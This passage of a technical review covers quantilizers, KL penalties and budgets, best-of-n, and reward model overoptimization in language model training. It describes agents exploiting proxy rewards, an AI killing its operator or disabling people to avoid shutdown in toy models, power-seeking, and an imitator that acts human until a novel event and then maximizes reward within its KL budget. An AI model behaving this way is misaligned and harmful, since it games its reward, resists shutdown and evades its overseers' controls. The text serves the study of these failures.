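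Carey then looks for the strategy with the best worst-case result. In the table, "score" means expected explicit reward.

| Implicit reward of any action | Best strategy | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|
| At most c, with no limit on losses | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c, with no limit on gains | Imitating or maximizing, whichever guarantees more | People's score − k, or the highest possible score − c |
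| No limit either way | Imitating | People's score − k |

In the trading example, k is $1,000. If c is zero, the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees $26,500 and an imitator guarantees $6,600. Suppose trades could also have hidden benefits of up to $2,000 each. Such benefits would allow larger hidden losses without lowering the human average, so the quantilizer's guarantee falls by another $18,000, to $8,500. With hidden benefits of up to $3,000, the quantilizer's guarantee falls below zero, while the imitator's stays at $6,600.

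When losses are limited to c but gains are unlimited, one rare human action might do enough good to make up for losing c on every other action. A quantilizer that drops this action could lose c whatever else it does, so it might as well take the highest-scoring action. When both gains and losses are unlimited, any departure from human behaviour could be disastrous, because the actions the agent takes more often than people do might be very harmful, and the ones it takes less often might have made up for that harm. The butterfly effect is an example of this.

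People do a lot of good that nobody writes into a reward, so hidden benefits are rarely exactly zero. Traders who study accounts, for instance, help keep prices accurate. A small limit on hidden benefits is plausible for a narrow task, but much less plausible for an agent that runs a company.

Carey also shows that an agent loses any guarantee if it takes even one action that people never take. This affects methods that add a reward for imitation to the ordinary reward and then choose the single action with the highest total. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a robot's joint, people have zero probability of taking any exact action. Such a method can therefore cause unlimited losses even though it rewards imitation.

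### Three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three games, each with a proxy reward that an agent could exploit:

| Game | Human games recorded | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Lasting longer and moving further forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
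| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The imitator was a neural network that learned to predict people's next move. The quantilizers learned in the same way, but only from the top half, quarter, tenth or hundredth of the human games, ranked by proxy reward.

In all three games, the quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizer. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better than the imitator, but those with larger q were hardly better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which sounds more favourable than these results.

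The quantilizer likely succeeded in Hopper partly because people who leaned further forward also tended to play better, so it learned from better games. It also had more games, since the best 1% was about 38 in Hopper but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, which is very few for training a network.

Carey had expected the best results in Video Pinball, the only one of the three games to which the guarantee applies. But lowering q in that game didn't clearly raise even the proxy reward, so the networks had probably not learned to play like the people they were meant to copy. The result is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to build a quantilizer than of how well a true one would do.

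### Attempts to make quantilizers practical

Quantilizers are not hard to build for moderate values of q, though LessWrong's *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, still describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. To quantilize a language model at q = 0.01, a developer can sample 1,000 answers, score them, and pick one of the ten best at random. At q = 10^−12, the same method would require over a trillion answers. The agent would have to search for good answers instead, and an ordinary search doesn't find them in the same proportions as people would give them.

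Benjamin Kolb proposed a way around this in *Scalable Soft Optimization*. The developer chooses a target for the total reward, and the agent tries to behave as people do on the occasions when they reach it. A higher target corresponds to a smaller q. Since training works better with a gradual reward than with a sharp cut-off, Kolb replaces the total reward r with

ln( 1 / (1 + e^(T − r)) ),

where T is the target. The new reward rises steadily below the target and then levels off. If the target is 50, going from 40 to 50 is worth 9.3 points, going from 50 to 60 is worth 0.7, and anything beyond that is worth almost nothing. The market crash, with a profit of 5,000, would be worth no more than the price gap, with a profit of 60.

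People who reached the target may have been lucky, and an agent that copies their behaviour may take the same gambles without the same luck. Kolb notes that the method can make an agent take too many or too few risks, depending on the situation. Adjustments exist, but the ideal ones are more complicated.

*AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* reports that Kolb and four colleagues tested practical versions of quantilization in early 2025. Quantilization did better than the usual method, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in both an ordinary reinforcement learning task and a language model task. This is encouraging, but the report is a short summary without figures. The team also struggled to find tasks with a suitable base policy, and identified only one of each kind.

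Far more research exists on best-of-n, which is simple to use with language models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, there is a "hacking threshold" beyond which more optimization lowers the true reward. The trading example has such a threshold near q = 0.05. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies the same problem by comparing best-of-n with a more pessimistic method on school mathematics questions, in search of a method that keeps improving with more computation.

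*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) is more favourable to best-of-n. It shows that, with a well-chosen n, best-of-n is optimal when success is measured by win-rate, which is how often its answer beats another in a direct comparison. This measure fits how developers train and test reward models, but it gives no extra weight to disasters. In the trading example, the 0.01-quantilizer does at least as well as a human trader 99.99 percent of the time, yet its average balance is −$39,500.

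### Modest goals and drastic means

An agent doesn't have to pursue its goal to the extreme to be dangerous. Suppose an AI wants only a few trillion paperclips, far fewer than it could make. If it expects people to switch it off before it finishes, the surest way to get its paperclips may still be to disable those people. The danger comes from the conflict between its goal and theirs, and choosing at random from the plans that work doesn't remove that conflict.

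*The murderous shortcut*, a 2024 post by Thomas Kwa, turns this into a small model. An AI has to place N bricks in a row while a human operator watches. At each step, the base policy has a 1 in 4 chance of placing a normal brick and a 1 in 4 chance of placing a wobbly one, and otherwise it almost always does nothing. It also has a 1 in 10^20 chance of pressing a button that kills the operator while placing a normal brick. The AI picks at random from the sequences that complete the tower, much as a quantilizer would.

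If both types of brick are acceptable, the operator is safe until the tower needs around 10^20 bricks. But suppose the operator is clumsy and knocks the tower over whenever it contains a wobbly brick. Killing the operator makes wobbly bricks usable, which doubles the number of ways to succeed at every remaining step. The odds that the AI kills the operator are then about 4p × 2^N, where p is the chance of pressing the button at each step.

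| Bricks needed | Chance that the AI kills the operator |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005% |
| 60 | 4% |
| 65 | 60% |
| 75 | 99.9% |

For a tower of 1,000 bricks, safety training would have to reduce p to about 2^−1000, which Kwa calls impossible. Kwa expects real actions that increase an agent's power, such as copying itself onto 1,000 servers, to work the same way, because they also give the agent many more ways to succeed.

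This result is compatible with the guarantee. The base policy finishes the 75-brick tower in about one of every 10^42 attempts, so an agent that always succeeds corresponds to a q of about 10^−42. At that q, the guarantee allows almost any behavior. With q at 0.001, a quantilizer would kill the operator less than once in 10^15 attempts, but it would almost never finish the tower.

A better base policy would remove the conflict between safety and success. Suppose the AI imitates skilled builders, who place a normal brick 99.9 percent of the time and are just as unlikely to press the button. They complete a 75-brick tower in 93 percent of attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.9 would then always succeed, and would kill the operator less than once in 10^18 attempts. So whether a quantilizer uses drastic means to reach a modest goal depends on how often the people in the base policy reach that goal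 by ordinary means.

The same reply applies to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which includes quantilizers in its mathematical analysis of power-seeking. Those quantilizers have a uniform base policy, under which every outcome is equally likely. If gaining power makes more outcomes possible, most of the high-scoring outcomes may well involve it. People don't choose uniformly, so even thousands of similar plans to seize power can have very little total probability under a base policy that imitates people.

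Another drastic step would be to build a maximizer and let it do the work. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation would be bizarre under its base policy. That was a safer assumption in 2016 than it is now, because many people now hand tasks to AI agents. A base policy that imitates them will make delegation fairly likely, and the guarantee will then be only as good as the agents people choose.

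The reply is convincing for tasks that people sometimes manage, as long as disasters are much rarer than successes. If people succeed once in a million attempts and cause a disaster once in a billion, a quantilizer that always succeeds will cause a disaster at most once in a thousand attempts. There is no such figure for tasks that nobody has ever managed. MIRI's example is an AI that has to cure cancer and could lower cancer rates by making another terminal illness more common. Most people would find that plan bizarre, but a base policy that imitates them might also be extremely unlikely to produce a plan that really cures cancer. The quantilizer's safety would then depend on which of two very small probabilities is smaller, and human behaviour provides almost no data on either.

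## KL penalties and KL budgets

Developers of language models rarely use quantilizers. Their usual anchor is a KL penalty, which subtracts a charge from the reward for every nat of divergence from the base policy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, give it as the standard objective for training on human feedback. If λ is the charge per nat, the agent maximizes

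E[ r(a) ] − λ · KL(π‖β).

### The best policy under a penalty

The best policy multiplies the base probability of every action by exp(r(a)/λ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π*(a) = β(a) · exp( r(a)/λ ) / Z, where Z = Σ β(a) · exp( r(a)/λ ).

To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(a) = λ ln(π*(a)/β(a)) + λ ln Z, and substitute that into the objective. The terms containing β cancel, leaving

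λ ln Z − λ · KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the agent's policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimal policy.

In the trading example from the previous section, without the market crash, suppose λ is $20,000 per nat. The agent then exploits the price gap on 19 percent of its decisions and bets on a rumour on 0.5 percent, compared with 2 percent and 5 percent for people. Its average profit is $23,500, compared with $7,600 for people, at a divergence of 0.45 nats. Unlike a quantilizer, it never reduces an action's probability to zero.

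*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula as an update of beliefs. The base policy is the prior, exp(r/λ) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. People exploit the price gap 0.08 times as often as they buy an index fund. Exploiting the gap earns $52,000 more, which is 2.6 times λ, so the update multiplies these odds by e^2.6, or 13.5. The agent therefore exploits the gap slightly more often than it buys the fund.

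On this reading, the penalty is useful even if the reward is perfect. Without it, the best policy for a language model is to produce the single highest-scoring text every time. Korbak and colleagues cite studies of translation, summarization and code in which training on reward alone made the output less fluent and less varied. With the penalty, the target of training is a whole distribution, π*. A developer can then ask separately whether π* is the right target and whether training gets close to it.

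But a proxy reward is misleading evidence when it is wrong, and nothing limits how strong this evidence can be. If we put the market crash back on the list, its profit of $5 million multiplies its probability by e^250, a number with 109 digits, so the agent crashes the market practically every time.

### A price or a ceiling

A KL penalty grows with the agent's divergence from people, but a large enough reward outweighs it. An agent that always crashes the market diverges from people by ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. With λ set at $20,000 per nat, the penalty is $276,000, far less than the $5 million profit from a crash. To hold crashes to ten times the human rate, as the 0.1-quantilizer does, λ would have to be about $2.2 million per nat. The profits from the other trades differ by at most $90,000, so with λ that high, the agent would hardly distinguish between them. It would earn about $7,800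 per decision, while the quantilizer earns $36,500.

Under a KL budget, the agent instead maximizes expected reward on the condition that KL(π‖β) is at most K. For any given reward, the best policy has the same exponential form as before, with λ set so that the divergence equals K, but a larger reward cannot push the divergence above K. Whether a crash pays $5 million or $5 billion, an agent with a budget of 0.45 nats can crash the market at most 4.6 percent of the time, which is still 46,000 times the human rate.

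In practice, a penalty often works much like a budget, because developers adjust λ during training to keep the divergence near a target (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart*). Cohen and colleagues' budget covers the agent's whole sequence of actions, and the agent must stay within it whatever it observes.

### Limiting an average or limiting every action

A quantilizer caps the density ratio of every action, while a KL budget caps only the average of its logarithm. Suppose a disastrous action has a base probability of one in a million and a higher proxy reward than any other action. An agent with a budget of 10 nats can choose it about 76 percent of the time. The disastrous action contributes 0.76 × ln(760,000), or 10.3 nats, to the KL divergence, and the other actions, which the agent takes less often than people do, subtract 0.3 nats.

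A quantilizer with q = e^−10 also has a divergence of 10 nats. But it can't make any action more than e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely as it is among people, so it chooses the disaster at most 2.2 percent of the time.

The gap widens for rarer disasters. Under a KL budget of K, an action with base probability b can reach a probability of at most about (K + 0.69)/ln(1/b). This limit depends on b only through its logarithm, so it falls much more slowly than the quantilizer's limit, which is proportional to b. The table also includes best-of-n with 60,000 draws, which has a divergence of at most 10 nats.

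| Base probability of the disaster | 10-nat budget | Best-of-60,000 | Quantilizer with q = e^−10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 76% | 5.8% | 2.2% |
| One in a billion | 52% | 0.006% | 0.0022% |
| One in a trillion | 39% | 0.000006% | 0.0000022% |

To keep the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster to at most 2.2 percent, a KL budget could be no more than 0.2 nats. A quantilizer with that divergence has q = 0.82, so it does little more than imitate.

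These figures are worst cases, since an agent seeks out a disaster only if the proxy reward favours it. KL divergence is also practical to measure because it is an average, which developers can estimate from the agent's own outputs. They can't find the largest density ratio among all possible outputs by sampling. Cohen and colleagues consider a worse alternative, total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. With a ceiling of 0.01 on that distance, an agent could have a 1% chance of doing something that people never do.

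### Where best-of-n falls

Best-of-n comes close to the quantilizer in the table because its density ratio can't exceed n.

Its KL divergence is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or a little under 6 nats for 1,000 draws. For years, researchers treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However many draws it makes, best-of-n can do no more than always give the better answer, so the divergence never passes ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when answers are so varied that the same one hardly ever comes up twice, as with long texts.

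*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives limits for the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes KL divergence. As the family's parameter grows, the measure approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio, and the limit for best-of-n rises to ln n. If the formula is accurate, the average and maximum log density ratios for best-of-n therefore never differ by much more than one nat, whereas for an agent with only a KL budget, the maximum can be almost anything.

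### How overoptimization grows

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far developers could push a proxy before true utility fell. Having people judge all the answers would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "gold" reward instead. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n.

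The proxy reward kept rising as the model moved away from its base policy. The gold reward rose at first, then peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward closely followed these curves:

- for best-of-n, d(A − B·d);
- for reinforcement learning, d(A − B·ln d).

A and B are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The curve peaks at d = A/2B and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the gold reward peaks at 5 nats, after about 400 draws, the whole gain is gone at 20 nats, which best-of-n would need over a billion draws to reach.

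Larger proxies were harder to exploit. B fell smoothly as the proxy grew, and the gold reward peaked higher. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it was better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

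The researchers discussed four ways in which a proxy can mislead. One is random error. If a proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy is real. Such noise slows progress but can't reverse it. The researchers expected a similar effect when a proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without causing it, and they thought their models too weak to actively manipulate a proxy. They therefore attributed the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on comparisons that longer answers won may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

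At a given KL divergence, training with a KL penalty produced a higher proxy reward than training without one, but no higher gold reward, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that this result may depend on the training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* takes the result as a hint that an explicit penalty may matter little in practice, even though the Bayesian reading holds only with such a penalty. On this evidence, keeping the divergence small protects the gold reward, however developers do it.

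### What later work has revised

The 2022 curves describe one set of models, judged by another model instead of by people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's judgments. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove overoptimization and may have made it worse.

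The true reward often rises and then falls, but not always. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that if the true reward is bounded, its average under best-of-n and similar methods has at most one turning point. The average can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

Which of these happens depends on where the proxy's errors are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows this with a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. The proxy still ranks the answers perfectly, so optimizing it never does harm, however far the agent diverges from the base policy. But a small divergence can do harm if the base policy already comes close to exploiting the proxy. In a case that Wahi reports, changing a prompt raised the rate at which an AI judge approved of a system's reasoning from 23 to 80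 percent. The system had adopted vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but was no more precise at finding defects.

The 2022 study found no simple rule for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives one from a model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. An agent with a budget of K nats can then gain at most

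σ√(2K)

over the base policy. And if it learned what people want from M comparisons, it can gain at most

σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The lower limit applies. If p is 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9 standard deviations and a million allow 5.4. A budget of 8 nats allows 4. The budget worth using therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

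The study tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. As predicted, the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached rose with the square root of ln M, which fitted the results far better than growth in proportion to M or its square root. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost equally well, so it is more certain that the growth is slow than that it follows this exact form. The gold reward again came from a model, and human preferences may behave differently.

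### When errors have heavy tails

The normal distribution in that model rules out extreme outliers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows what can happen without this assumption. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error X, and their result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that

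e^(sx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every s > 0.

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any KL budget above zero and any target, however high, there is a policy within the budget whose average proxy reward reaches the target. This policy behaves like the base policy nearly all the time but occasionally picks an answer whose proxy reward contains an enormous error.

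Suppose the error is independent of true utility and exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. For a given threshold t, consider a policy that raises the probability of an error above t from 1/t³ to 10/t, while keeping the relative probabilities of the answers with such errors the same.

| Threshold t | Probability under the base policy | Probability under the new policy | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
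|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One in a million | 10% | About 15 | 1.06 nats |
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 1% | About 15 | 0.15 nats |
| 1,000,000 | One in 10^18 | 0.001% | About 15 | 0.0003 nats |

True utility is the same in every row because the policy selects only for error. If the probability of an error above x were instead e^−x, which is a light tail, a gain of 10 would take about 10 nats at any high threshold.

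"Catastrophic" here means the optimization achieves nothing. If true utility is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the base policy is about as good as the base policy, and no worse. This no longer holds when harm can also be extreme, as in a market crash.

A cap on density ratios rules out the policy in the last row, which makes large errors ten trillion times more likely. But choosing only from the highest-scoring answers, as a quantilizer with a tiny q does, can also fail to improve true utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of true utility and have much heavier tails than it does, the average true utility of answers above a reward threshold returns to the base level as the threshold rises.

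Light tails help only if the errors are also unrelated to quality. Weakening the penalty can then raise true utility without limit. But suppose a proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly and makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Nearly all the highest scores then go to mediocre answers that the proxy happens to overrate, so strong optimization selects those answers.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, so true utility may grow too. They think the failure is more likely when developers hold divergence near a fixed value, because the agent can then raise its reward only by making its rare errors more extreme.

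#### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1 percent of the time would diverge from the language model by 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so it would be a very poor exploit.

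This suggests that these reward models have light-tailed errors, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and both models are small and old. Yet light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not produce the fall in gold reward that the OpenAI researchers measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality. If so, overoptimization in practice comes mostly from a problem that limiting KL divergence doesn't address, even when the tails are light.

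Financial returns, however, are known to be heavy-tailed, so a trading agent paid by profit could meet the condition. One remedy is to cap the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R, optimizing with a KL penalty can't multiply any action's probability by more than exp(R/λ), which is the same kind of guarantee that a quantilizer offers. But as Kwa and colleagues point out, an agent whose rewards and losses are cut off at some level has no reason to care about anything beyond it. A trading agent would then treat a loss that ruins the firm the same as a smaller loss that just reaches the cutoff.

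### Stopping earlier and trusting rewards less

Developers can also look for the point at which the true reward peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduces HedgeTune, which uses a sample of answers with known true rewards to calculate the best number of draws. It can also tune "soft" best-of-n, which picks one of the draws at random, favoring those with higher proxy rewards. In one test, the proxy misjudged only the top 5 percent of answers. With 50 or more draws, the tuned soft version got about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

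The sample limits how good the calibration can be. Even a sample of 60,000 answers has a 94 percent chance of containing no example of a disaster that occurs once in a million answers. The method is therefore suited to frequent, moderate errors, such as a preference for long answers.

The method in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* limits the average density ratio instead of the average of its logarithm, so rare actions count for much more. A quantilizer with q = e^−10 has an average density ratio of about 22,000. An agent under that limit could choose the one-in-a-million disaster at most 15 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent under the matching KL budget. The method draws answers from the base policy and accepts each with a probability that depends on its reward. The paper proves that, beyond a certain point, extra draws don't make the result worse. On school mathematics questions,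 the method's accuracy levelled off as the number of draws grew, while ordinary best-of-n became less accurate.

#### Marking down the unfamiliar

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that approach too conservative because it treats good unusual answers the same as bad ones. They instead reduce the reward for each answer according to how unfamiliar it is. To measure this, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward.

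The network was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and was also tested on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the highest accuracy best-of-n reached with any number of draws, then its accuracy with 512 draws.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus unfamiliarity | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
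| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Subtracting unfamiliarity prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, but less of it on the other two benchmarks. On those, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. This result is good evidence for staying close to typical behaviour when a reward is unreliable. It also means the reward model was of little use outside school mathematics, so the comparison favours any method that relies on it less.

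#### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) train the reward model itself to give more conservative scores. In each round, best-of-n finds the answers that the current reward model scores highest. Further training then lowers their scores relative to those of ordinary answers while keeping the model consistent with the human comparisons, so an answer keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it.

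On a standard summarization task, the share of best-of-n summaries that beat human-written ones rose from 32.0 to 39.2 percent. Xu and colleagues also used the new reward model for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The resulting model diverged far from the base policy but performed about as well as leading methods, or better. Large divergence therefore isn't harmful in itself, and a KL penalty can exclude good policies along with bad ones.

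Their theoretical guarantee compares the result only with policies whose answers the human comparisons cover. A trading agent's data might contain thousands of judgments about ordinary trades and none about fake orders. Pessimism would lower the score of fake orders if the search found them during training. If the search missed them, the comparisons wouldn't correct their score, and without the KL term nothing else would stop the agent from using them.

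## When the base policy is a learned model of people

Quantilizers, KL penalties and KL budgets all measure how far an agent departs from the base policy β. In the calculations so far, β exactly matched what people do, down to the one-in-a-million action. In practice, β is a model trained on a limited sample of human behaviour, so an agent that stays close to β stays close to an estimate of what people do.

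### Where the variety comes from

A quantilizer needs a range of actions to choose from, and it isn't obvious where that range should come from. Suppose the base policy is a model that predicts which order a particular trader will place on a particular afternoon, given the prices. A perfect predictor might give one order a probability of 99.9 percent, and a 0.1-quantilizer would then place that order at least 99 percent of the time. A poor predictor might give five orders 20 percent each, but only because it can't predict which one the trader would place. The other four may be orders the trader would never consider.

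One answer is to vary the circumstances. People often fail to choose a plan only because it didn't occur to them. Developers could ask the model what the person would do if the options came in a different order, if the room were slightly warmer, or if they had just thought of a random word, and then pool the answers. This can backfire when the change affects the decision itself. For example, imagining a warmer room gives misleading answers about whether someone should wear a jacket. Another answer is to model many people at once. A hundred traders who see the same prices will place different orders, though some will be reckless or dishonest.

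Language models make the second approach easy. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests having a model continue a text in which a good person explains how they would carry out a task, and quantilizing over the continuations. But the model might continue as someone who merely thinks they are good. If the text describes an extremely capable person, the plans improve, but the model might write as a biologist whose beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics easier. The post's main concern is small values of q, because a very rare continuation could come from a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist rather than from a human character.

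A probability from a learned model can reflect variation in what people do or the model's uncertainty about what they do. If β gives an unusual order a probability of 1 percent, traders may place it one time in a hundred, or they may never place it and the 1 percent is the model's remaining uncertainty about that. In the second case, a 0.1-quantilizer could place the order 10 percent of the time, and the guarantee that it does so at most ten times as often as people would be false.

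### Close to the model but far from the person

Cohen and colleagues' two-action example, mentioned at the start, shows that KL divergence has the same problem. An agent can match the imitator exactly and still be infinitely far from the person. This can happen even with a very good imitator. If a trusted trader never places fake orders and the imitator places them with a probability of 1 percent, the trader's divergence from the imitator is only ln(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats, which is excellent by the training standard.

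Training an imitator keeps KL(person‖imitator) small, and a KL budget keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small. Even together, these don't limit KL(agent‖person), the divergence that matters for safety, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality as ordinary distances do.

### What a careful imitator can't rule out

The agent in that example places fake orders only 1 percent of the time. An agent that seeks reward could do so far more often, and the paper's main theorem concerns how little it would have to diverge from the base policy to do this. Cohen and colleagues presented the paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025.

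The theorem uses an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every computer program that could be producing the data. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs count for more. Programs then gain or lose weight according to how well they predict. The imitator first watches trusted people act, and afterwards the agent takes over. The argument goes as follows:

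1. Choose an event that is easy to describe and has never happened before, such as an action that will probably send an email to the White House.
2. For every program that models the people, there is a second program that behaves identically until this event and then searches for the actions with the highest reward.
3. The second program is longer by at most some number of bits, Δ. The extra code describes the reward, the event, how much reward to aim for, and how to search.
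4. The second program therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Both make the same predictions until the event, so no earlier data can change this ratio.
5. When the event happens, the imitator gives a probability of at least 2^−Δ to the people becoming reward maximizers from then on.
6. An agent that does maximize reward from then on has a divergence of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, for the rest of its life.

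As a formula, the bound in bits is

KL(π‖β) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(v·p) + d.

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x, U is the reward function, E is the event, and v is the target for total reward. The probability that the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far is p, and d is a constant for the search code. A reward function that only adds up a stream of rewards can be computed by a very short program. The target can be any value below the best achievable, which leaves some freedom to choose one that makes v·p a simple number.

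If Δ is 30, the imitator may assign the switch to maximizing a probability of about one in a billion, so on its own it would almost never switch. An agent with a budget of 21 nats could switch every time, and one with 10 nats about half the time. A 0.1-quantilizer would switch at most once in 100 million times, so a cap on the density ratio protects much better against the small probabilities an imitator assigns to such a switch.

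This also qualifies the earlier argument that a few ordinary evenings are enough to show that a trader doesn't plan without limit. Those evenings are evidence against the theory that traders always plan without limit, but not against the theory that they will start after some event that hasn't happened yet.

The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could take control of its own reward, is clever enough to realize this, and has no safe way to earn as much. Such an agent could act like a person until something new happened, and only then use its budget.

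They call the constant d small but give no figure. In an ordinary programming language, code for a search over plans would probably take at least hundreds of bits, and a budget of 20 nats is only about 29 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a tight budget fails. It is a stronger argument against budgets that grow with the length of the task, because Δ stays the same as the task gets longer. At a tenth of a nat per word, an agent that writes a million words has a budget of 100,000 nats, enough for an 18-kilobyte program.

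#### Why more data barely helps

The amount of human data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the simplest event that hasn't happened yet takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to an adult last month with the simplest new thing in a baby's second month.

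They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the elapsed time. The proof uses time steps as events. Reaching step 10^100, for example, is a new event with a very short description, and however long an agent has been running, there is always a round-numbered step it has yet to reach.

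But the proof includes events at any time in the future, and an agent that runs for a year will never reach step 10^100. Practical experience is better evidence for such an agent. Cohen and colleagues point out that self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions even though their developers have enormous datasets.

#### Total variation distance is worse

Limiting the agent's total variation distance from the base policy instead could make things worse. Moving 1 percent of probability from one action to another uses up the same amount of the allowed distance whichever action receives it, so the agent gives all of it to the action with the highest reward, however unlike human behavior that action is. Cohen and colleagues prove that only reward-maximizing actions become more likely under such a limit, even if the base policy is a perfect model of people.

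In the trading example, the ceiling of 0.01 mentioned earlier would allow about $10 million of expected damage per decision.

### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on the text-prediction version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation and was also the base policy for the teacher. Another model scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher was trained by reinforcement learning with that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

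They first tried the usual penalty per token. Once the teacher found a strategy with a high reward, the penalty was too small to restrain it, but with a larger penalty the teacher never started to improve. They then built a network that could not exceed its budget.

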